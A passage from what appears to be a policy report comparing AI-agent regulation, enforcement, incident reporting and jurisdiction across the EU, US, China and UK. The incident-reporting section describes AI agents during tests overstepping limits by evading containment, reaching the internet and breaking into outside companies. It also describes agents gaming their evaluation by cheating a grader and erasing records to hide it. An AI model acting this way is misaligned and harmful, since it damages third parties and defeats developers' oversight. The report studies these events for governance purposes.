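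The AI Office has opened separate channels for complaints from the public, from whistleblowers, and from companies that build on someone else's model. If the American developer refused to explain its model's limits, for example, the Dublin company could complain through the last channel.

### Criticisms of the EU's system

*Regulating AI Agents* offers the most detailed criticism of how the EU enforces the AI Act, citing divided supervision, industry influence and too few staff.

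**Divided supervision.** In the purchasing case, the AI Office would deal with the American developer, an Irish authority with the Dublin company and a German one with the manufacturer. If the agent ordered too much because the model and the Dublin company's instructions worked badly together, no single authority would handle the whole case.

The Digital Omnibus partly addresses this objection. According to its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the AI Office alone supervises an AI system whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the model it runs on. Exceptions include AI in regulated products, AI in critical infrastructure, and some systems used by police, banks and courts. The office can inspect business premises in the EU, copy records and seal rooms, with help from national authorities if a company resists. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask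 the office to act, and the office must respond within four months.

This doesn't help with the Dublin company's agent, or with the many other business agents built on another company's model.

National authorities have also been slow to prepare. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Some of the others may have done so since, and the main duties for high-risk systems do not begin until December 2027.

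**Reliance on industry.** Most members of the committee that writes the technical standards for high-risk systems come from companies. A standard may explain how to measure an agent's accuracy without setting a minimum score. The Code of Practice likewise lets model developers choose "appropriate" safety measures if they justify the choice. Providers mostly decide for themselves whether their AI systems are high-risk, which can be difficult. *Regulating AI Agents* cites a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts couldn't classify nearly 40%.

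Some of this is reasonable, because companies know the most about their own models and a fixed list of safety measures would soon be out of date. The Commission can write common specifications if the standards process fails, and the AI Office can evaluate a model itself instead of accepting the developer's results. These powers address the criticism only if the office has staff who can evaluate models and judge developers' explanations.

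Thin staffing is the most serious of the three criticisms. The AI Office had about 125 employees in late 2025, close to its target of 140, but they worked across six units, several of them unrelated to enforcement. METR, which concentrates on a narrow set of risks from advanced models, had 30 employees. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit alone and 200 working on the Act as a whole.

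Low pay makes it harder for the AI Office to hire. *Regulating AI Agents* puts base salaries for senior technical staff there at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at UK AISI and $200,000 to $340,000 for technical roles at METR. The companies the office supervises pay considerably more.

The EU has started to respond. The Omnibus requires it to give the AI Office "adequate resources", but only within the ordinary budget process, so the clause doesn't guarantee any money. More usefully, the office can recover its enforcement costs from companies whose AI systems break the rules. In late summer it was advertising about 40 more posts, according to Forkast, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser for testing models. The Commission says it now has the structures and skills to use its powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a less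 optimistic view from the think tank Pour Demain, which recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

Forty more staff would help, but some may be lawyers or administrators rather than engineers, and the office has to check more than 30 sets of answers. It will probably have to concentrate on a few large developers. That would be reasonable for catastrophic risks, but it would leave most agent providers to the national authorities.

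*Regulating AI Agents* also notes that the AI Act doesn't let individuals sue over a breach. They can complain to an authority or sue under other laws, but if the authority does nothing, nobody else can enforce the Act's duties.

### Federal cases in the United States

The FTC acts against agent providers mainly by enforcing the ban on deceptive practices. Its best-known case was against DoNotPay, which advertised its software as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the software performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence.

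In August 2025 the agency sued Air AI, which sold small businesses a conversational AI that it said could replace human sales staff. The agency accused the company of deceiving customers about how much they could earn and about refunds, and said some had lost as much as $250,000. Air AI's product was much closer to an agent than DoNotPay's, but the case was still about sales claims.

In April 2025, federal prosecutors criminally charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors. The founder had raised more than $40 million by saying that the app's AI could complete purchases on its own. According to the indictment, workers in the Philippines were completing them by hand.

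In all three cases, the government accused someone of exaggerating what the software could do. An agent that does more than its user wanted raises a different problem. If the Dublin company had advertised that its agent "never exceeds your budget", the €400,000 order would be evidence of deception. If the company had promised nothing about budgets, the FTC would have to argue that selling the agent without a spending limit was unfair, which requires showing substantial harm that customers couldn't reasonably avoid. A business customer could often have avoided the harm by setting a limit elsewhere, for example with its bank.

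The FTC's priorities also change with the administration. In December 2025 the agency cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose software wrote product reviews, citing the administration's AI policy. Its general powers over AI remained the same, but companies had less reason to fear that it would use them.

### State attorneys general

For several years, state officials have enforced laws that are not specific to AI against companies that sell or use it. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies over accuracy claims for AI that summarised hospital patients' records. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations that included unfair lending by an automated model. California's case against the OpenAI Foundation, mentioned earlier, will test how far such laws apply when a company's AI agents cause the breach.

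Attorneys general can also use their power over charities and company structure. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring in October 2025. In return, it made commitments that included keeping a safety committee that can stop a model's release. No state AI statute gave officials the power to demand such a committee. The attorneys general had this leverage because OpenAI began as a charity, so they wouldn't have it over most other developers.

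The state laws written for frontier models have little enforcement record. SB 53 has applied for less than a year, and California does not appear to have collected a penalty under it. New York's law does not apply yet.

### Florida's request to halt new models

On September 28, 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. The injunction would stop the company from building new models without independent guardrails and would keep minors off ChatGPT, according to Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*. Kveglis (2026), in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, says the halt would last until additional safety measures are in place.

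Florida Attorney General Uthmeier has requested an emergency order to stop OpenAI from developing models, as part of a lawsuit from the summer that alleges a connection between ChatGPT and a mass shooting (Bonifacic (2026), *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*). He argues that OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz (2026), *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). OpenAI replied that it supports practical AI policies and additional safeguards and continues to work on safety.

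Reports differ on what the independent check would involve. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development* refers to independent safety approvals, while Stan refers to guardrails. If approvals were required, someone would have to examine each model and allow the company to continue, which would amount to a licensing system supervised by a judge. Guardrails might only require OpenAI to install safeguards that outsiders had designed or checked.

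Florida faces serious obstacles in either case. A Florida court normally grants a temporary injunction only if the applicant is likely to win, would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, has no other adequate remedy, and can show that the order serves the public interest. A shooting linked to conversations with ChatGPT supports changing ChatGPT much more strongly than it supports stopping work on every future model. The judge would also have to decide who counts as independent and how safe a model must be, without a detailed statute to consult. OpenAI could object that one state shouldn't control research carried out in another.

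The case concerns a chatbot rather than agents, but an order against new models would also affect every agent provider waiting to build on them. Such an order would go further than the EU's powers in one respect, because the AI Act lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the European market but not impose a general halt on developing new ones.

### China and the United Kingdom

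The CAC has acted against AI products more often than any of the Western regulators, mostly over content. It took action against two ByteDance products, the video editing app Jianying and the image and video generator Jimeng, for failing to label AI-generated content properly. These cases show that the CAC enforces its labelling rules against a very large company, but not how it would treat an agent that placed a wrong order or entered someone else's system.

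The CAC said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including agents, in the first phase of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI. But many products that Chinese platforms call agents are user-customised chatbots, and the campaign also targeted face-swapping tools and unlabelled content. The number is therefore weak evidence of action against agents as this report defines them.

The CAC can impose large fines under other laws. In 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan (then $1.2 billion) over data and security violations. An agent provider that collected personal data illegally could face a similar case. If a provider only ignored the Implementation Opinions, the CAC would have to find that it had also broken a binding law before penalizing it.

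British regulators have mostly explained how they would apply their powers to agents. In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority told businesses that they are responsible under consumer law for what their AI agents do, just as they are for what their employees do. It has also considered whether agents could steer shoppers towards particular products or help sellers keep prices high. The Information Commissioner's Office says that organisations remain responsible for data protection when they use agents. In February 2026 it opened an investigation into X and xAI over the Grok chatbot, but that was about sexualised images, not agents.

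Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to impose fines for breaches of consumer law without going to court, so it could probably act faster against a shop whose agent misled British customers than the FTC could against an American shop. It would be less help to the Munich manufacturer's counterparts, because British consumer law mainly protects individuals.

### The claim that American enforcement is weak

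The White House accord and the review of frontier models are voluntary, which is why critics often call American enforcement weak, but AI companies in the United States also face action by federal agencies, states and private plaintiffs. The Commerce Department got two models taken offline within hours, Florida has asked a court to stop a company's research, and private suits such as *Mobley v. Workday* can continue even if no regulator acts. No European authority has yet done anything as disruptive to a frontier developer under the AI Act.

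American enforcement is hard to predict, however. Companies can't easily plan for an export-control order whose reasoning is secret, or for an injunction that depends on one judge in Florida. Either the federal government's attacks on state AI laws or a change of attorney general could remove a threat that seemed serious a year earlier. The European process is slower, but a developer can read the steps in advance and appeal to a court that has full power to change the fine.

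American officials mostly act after someone has lied or suffered harm, which is the more important weakness. SB 53 lets California punish a developer for breaking its published framework, but doesn't give the state a right to test the model. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model before anything goes wrong. If it uses that power well, it will have an advantage that the United States couldn't match by raising fines.

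The comparison makes little difference for the purchasing agent because its €400,000 order breaches no AI-specific duty in Europe or the United States. Even a regulator that can fine up to $900 million would have no breach to penalize.

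## Incident reporting and the agent break-ins of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each confirmed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. No AI law in the United States or the EU clearly required the companies to report the break-ins, and outsiders know about them mainly because the companies chose to disclose them. Criminal law is hard to apply to these cases because hacking offences usually require a person who intended to gain access.

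### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that other developers publish. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and some to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards so that the test would measure their full abilities. It had tried to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they got around both restrictions.

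OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in the test. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found one another on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

The two companies' accounts give this sequence:

- May 12: during training, an agent left a note for other agents in an internal software service, which gradually became a message board. Later that month, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board and reaching the internet without permission.
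- June 27: a security alert led staff to similar activity. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
- July 5: after the agents' heavy use caused an outage, OpenAI took the service offline and removed their access. Testing resumed on July 7, and within a day the agents had a new message board.
- July 11 to 13: agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- July 16: Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible. It had already told law enforcement.
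- July 17: OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- July 20: OpenAI connected the attack to its own test and told Hugging Face.
- July 21: OpenAI told the public.

Fortune (2026) emphasised that OpenAI took a week to realise its agents were running the attack. The earlier delay seems more serious, because a team had seen warning signs almost two months before, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand how important those signs were.

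According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets, but no evidence of tampering with public models. The agents also got into four accounts on four other services, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update on July 28, and took control of an OpenAI research cluster. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents also took over DseWiki, a German programming site, and posted more than 18,000 messages. That account is an AI-generated summary, so it is weaker evidence than the companies' own reports.

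The agents were trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by other means, but they believed the grading software would also check how they had found it. It didn't, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

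The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts, examined the case in September. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) quotes the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, who said that three conditions for losing control of AI had occurred together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, mainly interprets the companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. It does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is.

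The panel also warns in its press release that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", which goes further than the evidence. OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test can fall more than 100-fold when they run with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. Probably the best argument for making companies report incidents is the panel's observation that no single company or country sees enough of them to identify every pattern.

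### The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own past test runs, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes. It found three break-ins. A fourth came to light in August, while the company was assembling records for METR, and a search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others as severe. Anthropic's September assessment covers all four:

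- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January 2026 after it was unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the test's fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but carried on, downloading user data and deleting records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and the model went on to enter a security company's systems.
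- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it realised that its target was real.

In all four tests, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model worked alone in each case, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence.

Anthropic identified the first three cases on July 24, began notifying the affected organisations on July 27 and told the public on July 30. The first two organisations it reached had not noticed anything. By September it had notified everyone affected.

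Anthropic's explanation changed between July and September. In July, it called the cases closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. For the September assessment, researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model usually went ahead anyway, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as reckless and the reasoning behind it as biased. Under a law that required only one prompt report, the official record would have contained only the more forgiving July explanation.

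CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. Of the models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, only OpenAI's attacked Hugging Face, though the summary in the OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) can be read as saying that all three developers' models did.

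### Reporting duties compared

| Rule | What counts as an incident | Who reports, and to whom | How fast | Does the public learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Frontier developer, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
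| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same | Frontier developer, to the new state office | 72 hours | Yearly report by the office |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Provider, to the national authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Not required |
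| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Serious incidents; the Code of Practice includes serious cybersecurity breaches | Model developer, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | Not required |
| China's cybersecurity incident measures, since November 2025 | Harm to a network or its data above the lowest of four grades | Operator of the affected network, usually to the provincial cyberspace authority | 4 hours; 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Not required |

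China has by far the shortest reporting deadline, but its rule covers damage to networks from any cause. A leak of one million people's data or a direct loss of 5 million yuan is enough to require a report. The operator of the affected network must file the report, but may not know that an AI agent was involved.

The EU places similar duties on victims. A company that loses personal data generally has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority, and companies in important sectors must send an early warning of a significant cyber incident within 24 hours. The UK has no reporting law specific to AI, though its data protection law also sets a 72-hour limit.

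### Whether a break-in during an internal test counts

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines this question under the laws of California and New York and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. All three laws define a "critical safety incident" using the same four categories. Three categories require actual harm, such as an injury, and the Hugging Face incident caused no such harm. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to produce it and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

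Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena doubted that the incident met all of these conditions, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* also says it probably fell below the threshold. OpenAI's August report strengthens the case for reporting. It found that models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their records to hide their cheating from the evaluator, and the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception.

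The remaining condition concerns catastrophic risk. OpenAI has called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which California could cite against it. OpenAI could answer that nobody was hurt and that the damage was far below the law's $1 billion threshold. Either side could win that argument, which is a flaw in a reporting rule. As Arnold and Llerena point out, officials need the report to learn the facts that determine whether the company had to send one. Anthropic's four cases almost certainly fall outside the definition because they involved no concealment or physical harm.

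OpenAI may have reported the incident to California anyway. SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't easily check.

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the incident probably falls outside the EU AI Act's reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the duty to report serious incidents applies to models already on it. This is persuasive for OpenAI's research model, which the company never intended to release, but less so for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun releasing to selected partners in June, before its agents took part in the attack. If any of those partners were in the EU, the exemption might not cover the incident. Claude Opus 4.7 raises a further problem, because Anthropic discovered the break-ins only after it had released the model.

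Lawmakers had a reasonable purpose for the exemption, which was to let researchers experiment without the paperwork that a product requires. But the most dangerous tests happen before release, often with safeguards turned off, and a victim suffers the same damage whether or not the attacking model is on sale. Küsters compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones.

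China's measures make no exception for tests. If OpenAI's research cluster had been in China, the company would have had to consider reporting the damage to its own network, whether or not it had released the models.

### Why earlier detection matters more than a shorter deadline

OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents' role on the day it discovered the link, and told the public a day later. Anthropic took three days to start notifying victims and six to inform the public. Both companies acted well within California's 15-day deadline, so a shorter one would have changed little.

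The long delays came before the incidents were discovered. Anthropic did not notice its January case for about seven months, and probably never would have if it had not gone back to look. SB 53's reporting deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that never reviews its old test records has fewer incidents to report and faces no deadline for the ones it missed.

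A duty to monitor tests and review the records would address this, but it would be hard to meet. Küsters notes that some of OpenAI's agents appear to have recognised in their written reasoning that they were doing something illegitimate. It was hard to pick out such passages among millions of records while the tests were running, without raising so many false alarms that staff stopped responding.

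A developer should also have to warn the victims, which none of the rules in the table clearly requires. The organisations that had noticed nothing probably needed a warning more than any regulator did, because a company that doesn't know about a break-in can't change its passwords or tell its customers.

Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws should require developers to report unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures, even when nobody has been hurt and the model is unreleased. They would accept periodic reports for less urgent events. Developers might then report many harmless oddities, or test less thoroughly to avoid finding events they would have to report. Arnold and Llerena would therefore set minimum standards for testing and let companies combine and anonymise some reports. That should reduce the problem, though a regulator would still need staff who could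 recognise the serious cases.

The industry accepts part of this. In May, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, called for "timely notification" to the right parties. It matters who chooses those parties, because a company may prefer to tell its competitors' security teams before it tells an official who can fine it.

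### What authorities did

**United States.** OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) reports that the FBI became involved in the Hugging Face case. Alabama opened an investigation, and its attorney general called the incident an "AI lab leak", according to The Irish Times' *Report finds 700 ‘rogue’ OpenAI agents worked together on hack* (2026). As of early December, no federal agency appears to have penalised any of the four companies for a break-in. In June, the government reacted more harshly to a possible danger, using export controls against two Anthropic models.

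UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) describes two bipartisan bills that members of Congress introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would give federal officials emergency powers to intervene. The FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, includes incident reporting and independent audits. Neither appears to have become law. The most direct federal response so far is the promise about hacking in the voluntary White House accord.

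**European Union.** The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by July 31, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official as saying that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public. If so, voluntary contact worked, at least for the first notice. The formal requests that followed in October covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny.

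*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. Officially, the Commission is still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That theory may avoid the limits of the narrow reporting duty, but the Commission would still have to overcome the exemption for research. Another difficulty is that the break-ins happened before the Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, although the duties themselves had applied for a year.

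**United Kingdom.** In the best-known British case, the government's UK AISI disclosed on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. No British regulator appears to have opened a case over the break-ins at the four companies.

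Hugging Face, one of the victims, has its headquarters in New York and an office in Paris. Anthropic has not named the companies its models attacked. It has a good reason, since publicity could expose them to further attacks, but without the names it is hard for outsiders to tell which countries' authorities were involved. The Commission had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic whether any of the organisations were in the EU.

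### Computer-crime law when nobody meant to break in

Some offences under the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act cover damage caused recklessly or even by accident, but the access must be intentional. OpenAI's staff intended their agents to attack test machines that OpenAI was entitled to attack. They had not chosen Hugging Face as a target and had tried to keep the agents off the internet.

The agents' written reasoning would be damning if a person had produced it. One agent's reasoning identified the target of its attack as an outside company and included the line, "This is arguably unauthorized." But software can't be a defendant, and the appeals court in *Amazon v. Perplexity* treated an AI assistant as a tool, so a prosecutor would have to look for intent in the people who used the agents.

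OpenAI's early warnings make the case less clear. Staff knew by the end of June that agents were getting around their restrictions, and testing resumed in July. An American court can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge if a person believed that a crime was very likely and took steps to avoid learning the truth. The published accounts don't show that anyone at OpenAI did this. In 1987 an appeals court let a jury decide what a bank knew by combining what its different employees knew. Even if a court applied that idea to OpenAI, knowing that agents could reach the internet is different from intending them to hack another company.

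British law comes closer in one respect, because the Computer Misuse Act 1990 does not require the intent to gain access to be directed at any particular computer. An engineer who told an agent to break into a test machine might therefore satisfy that part of the offence, but prosecutors must also prove that the engineer knew the access was unauthorised. In Germany, intent can include recognising a possible result and accepting it. A manager who realised that agents might attack outsiders and let the test continue anyway would face a greater legal risk there than in the United States. Germany does not hold companies criminally liable, but it can impose administrative fines on them.

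A new offence of carelessly letting an AI agent break into a computer would cover these cases, but it would put companies at risk of prosecution for testing their models for dangerous abilities and admitting what they find. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of records partly to find evidence against its own models, and few lawyers would recommend such a search if it were likely to lead to prosecution. A civil duty to contain tests, warn victims and pay for the damage seems better suited to accidents. Criminal penalties make more sense for people who knowingly let an attack continue or conceal it afterwards.

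### Reporting the break-in in Shenzhen

In the purchasing case, the American developer would have no duty to report the break-in under SB 53, because nobody was hurt and the developer was not deceived. If it had signed the EU's Code of Practice and its model posed systemic risk, it would have to report a serious breach to the AI Office within five days of learning of its model's role. The Dublin company would have no duty to report under the AI Act, because its agent is not high-risk.

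The Shenzhen seller would have the shortest reporting deadline, four hours, but only if it noticed the break-in and the damage was large enough. If the agent had only copied a price list, nobody would have to tell the authorities under these rules, and the companies in Dublin and Munich probably wouldn't have to tell the seller.

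## Which country's rules reach an agent that crosses borders

The EU's AI Act applies to all three companies behind the purchasing agent, and China's Cybersecurity Law could apply to them because of the break-in in Shenzhen. Neither law would help the seller much. The seller would have to find out whose agent had entered its system, and then probably sue in Germany or Ireland.

A case like this raises four problems, and solving one of them doesn't solve the others:

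- Whose law applies?
- Which company is responsible for the agent?
- What should a company do if two countries' laws conflict?
- How can a victim or an authority get evidence or money from abroad?

A legislature can decide alone how far its law applies, by writing a broad clause. But tracing an agent takes technical standards that companies in several countries use, and getting evidence or money usually takes help from a foreign court. That may be why AI statutes define their scope at length but contain little about these other tasks.

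### How far the EU's AI Act reaches

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers providers that put an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and deployers located in the EU. It also covers foreign providers and deployers if their system's output "is used in the Union". The American developer is subject to the Act because it supplies its model to Dublin, and the other two companies are subject to it because they are in the EU.

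The clause on output is meant to stop companies from evading the EU AI Act. *Recital 22* of the Act explains that a European company could hire a foreign one to run an AI system for it, so that the system itself was never sold or used in the EU. If the Munich manufacturer paid a firm in Singapore to run a purchasing agent and send back the results, the Act would still apply to that firm.

The same clause could also cover companies that don't expect it. If the Singapore supplier used its own agent to write a quotation for Munich, the quotation would be output used in Germany, and the supplier would become a deployer under the Act. It would have few duties, since selling parts isn't a high-risk use. The recital refers to output "intended" for use in the EU, but the binding article has no such limit. A cautious company would follow the article, though a regulator is unlikely to pursue someone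 whose client happened to forward a report to Munich.

The clause applies more clearly to documents an agent produces than to actions it takes. If an agent run from Shenzhen broke into the manufacturer's database, nobody in Germany would be using its output in the ordinary sense, so it is unclear whether the Act would apply to whoever ran the agent.

A foreign company can be hard to contact even when the law covers it, so Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires foreign developers to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before putting a general-purpose model on the EU market. The representative checks that the developer has drawn up the technical documentation, keeps a copy and answers the AI Office's requests. It must resign if it has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

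Article 22 of the EU AI Act similarly requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative, but only from December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Authorities can fine companies that fail to do so, and can also fine representatives, according to Friedl (2025), a lawyer at Taylor Wessing.

The Act's explanatory text, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 82*, has the broader aim that somebody in the EU should be able "under all circumstances" to inform the authorities about an AI system's compliance. The articles don't fully achieve this. If the Dublin company moved to Boston and kept selling its agent in Munich, it would need no representative, because the agent isn't high-risk and the company doesn't develop a model.

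### American and Chinese rules outside their borders

The duties in California's SB 53 depend on whether a company has trained a frontier model, so a few Californian customers would not bring the Dublin company under it. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) oversimplifies SB 53 by describing California's AI laws as applying to any company that makes AI available to Californians, wherever the company is based. New York's RAISE Act, as passed in 2025, covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

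A state court can hear a case against a foreign company only if the company has enough connection with the state. The US Constitution also limits how much a state can burden trade elsewhere, but in 2023 the Supreme Court refused to strike down a California pork law merely because it affected farmers in other states. That ruling makes it harder to challenge SB 53 solely because it affects companies outside California.

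Federal law can reach further. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act protects foreign computers if their use affects American commerce, so it might protect the Shenzhen seller's system if the seller exports to the United States. Export controls can affect foreign customers through their supplier. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June 2026, customers around the world lost access to two models, although American authorities had no power over most of those customers.

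China's interim measures on generative AI apply to foreign services offered to the public in mainland China, and the CAC can have such a service blocked if it breaks the rules. The Cybersecurity Law is more relevant to an agent that only a manufacturer's own staff use. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, point out that amendments in force since January 1, 2026 extended this law's reach abroad. The law's clause on foreign attackers previously covered attacks on critical infrastructure, which is unlikely to include a parts seller. The clause now covers foreign activity that endangers China's cybersecurity more generally, and the authorities can freeze assets if the consequences are serious.

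For the break-in, the laws apply roughly as follows:

| Law | American developer | Dublin company | Munich manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Applies, with duties for models | Applies, with light duties | Applies, with light duties |
| California's SB 53 | Applies if it is a frontier developer | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Possible, but needs intentional access | The same | The same |
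| China's Cybersecurity Law | Possible, if it took part in the activity | Possible | Possible |
| China's generative AI measures | Don't apply | Don't apply | Don't apply |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and argues that every regime it compares regulates data and models, but not the agent at the moment it acts. This describes the AI Act's treatment of the purchasing agent well, but it is too sweeping as a general claim. Computer-crime law governs actions, and China's Opinions and Singapore's framework address an agent's permissions, though neither is binding.

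### Which law decides the private claims

The seller's claim for compensation depends on a separate set of rules. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists several places whose law might govern an AI system: where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer or deployer is based, and where the people it affects are. For the Shenzhen break-in, that could mean the law of Ireland, Germany, the United States or China.

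The seller could bring the claim where either company is based. To decide which country's law applies, German and Irish courts must follow an EU regulation known as Rome II, which normally selects the law of the country where the damage occurred. They would therefore judge the break-in mostly under Chinese law, which by default bases liability on fault.

The €400,000 order would probably come under different law. Germany and Singapore have both joined the UN convention on the international sale of goods, which applies unless the parties exclude it. The convention leaves the effect of a mistake to national law, and a German court would normally apply the law of the seller's country if the contract named no other. A judge in Munich might then have to apply Singapore law, including *Quoine v B2C2*, a decision on what a programmer knew about a mistaken trade.

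### Tracing an agent to a company

None of this helps until the seller knows whom to sue. It might find only a login and a cloud company's network address in its records. Even Hugging Face, a technology company, did not know whose agents were responsible when it disclosed its break-in in July 2026.

Many companies can't reliably tell their own agents apart. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys, which are passwords for software. Only 21.9% treated agents as having their own identities. When agents share a key, the key's activity log doesn't show which agent did what.

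Three shared protocols already do some of the work:

- OAuth 2.0 lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. It is good at recording a single grant of authority, from a user to one program.
- The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. Once an agent gets into an MCP server, it can use every tool there without a further identity check, and records of its actions may be scattered among those tools.
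- Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google developed, lets agents find each other and share tasks. Each agent publishes an "Agent Card" with its abilities and contact point. The card can carry a digital signature, but no independent body checks whether what it states is true.

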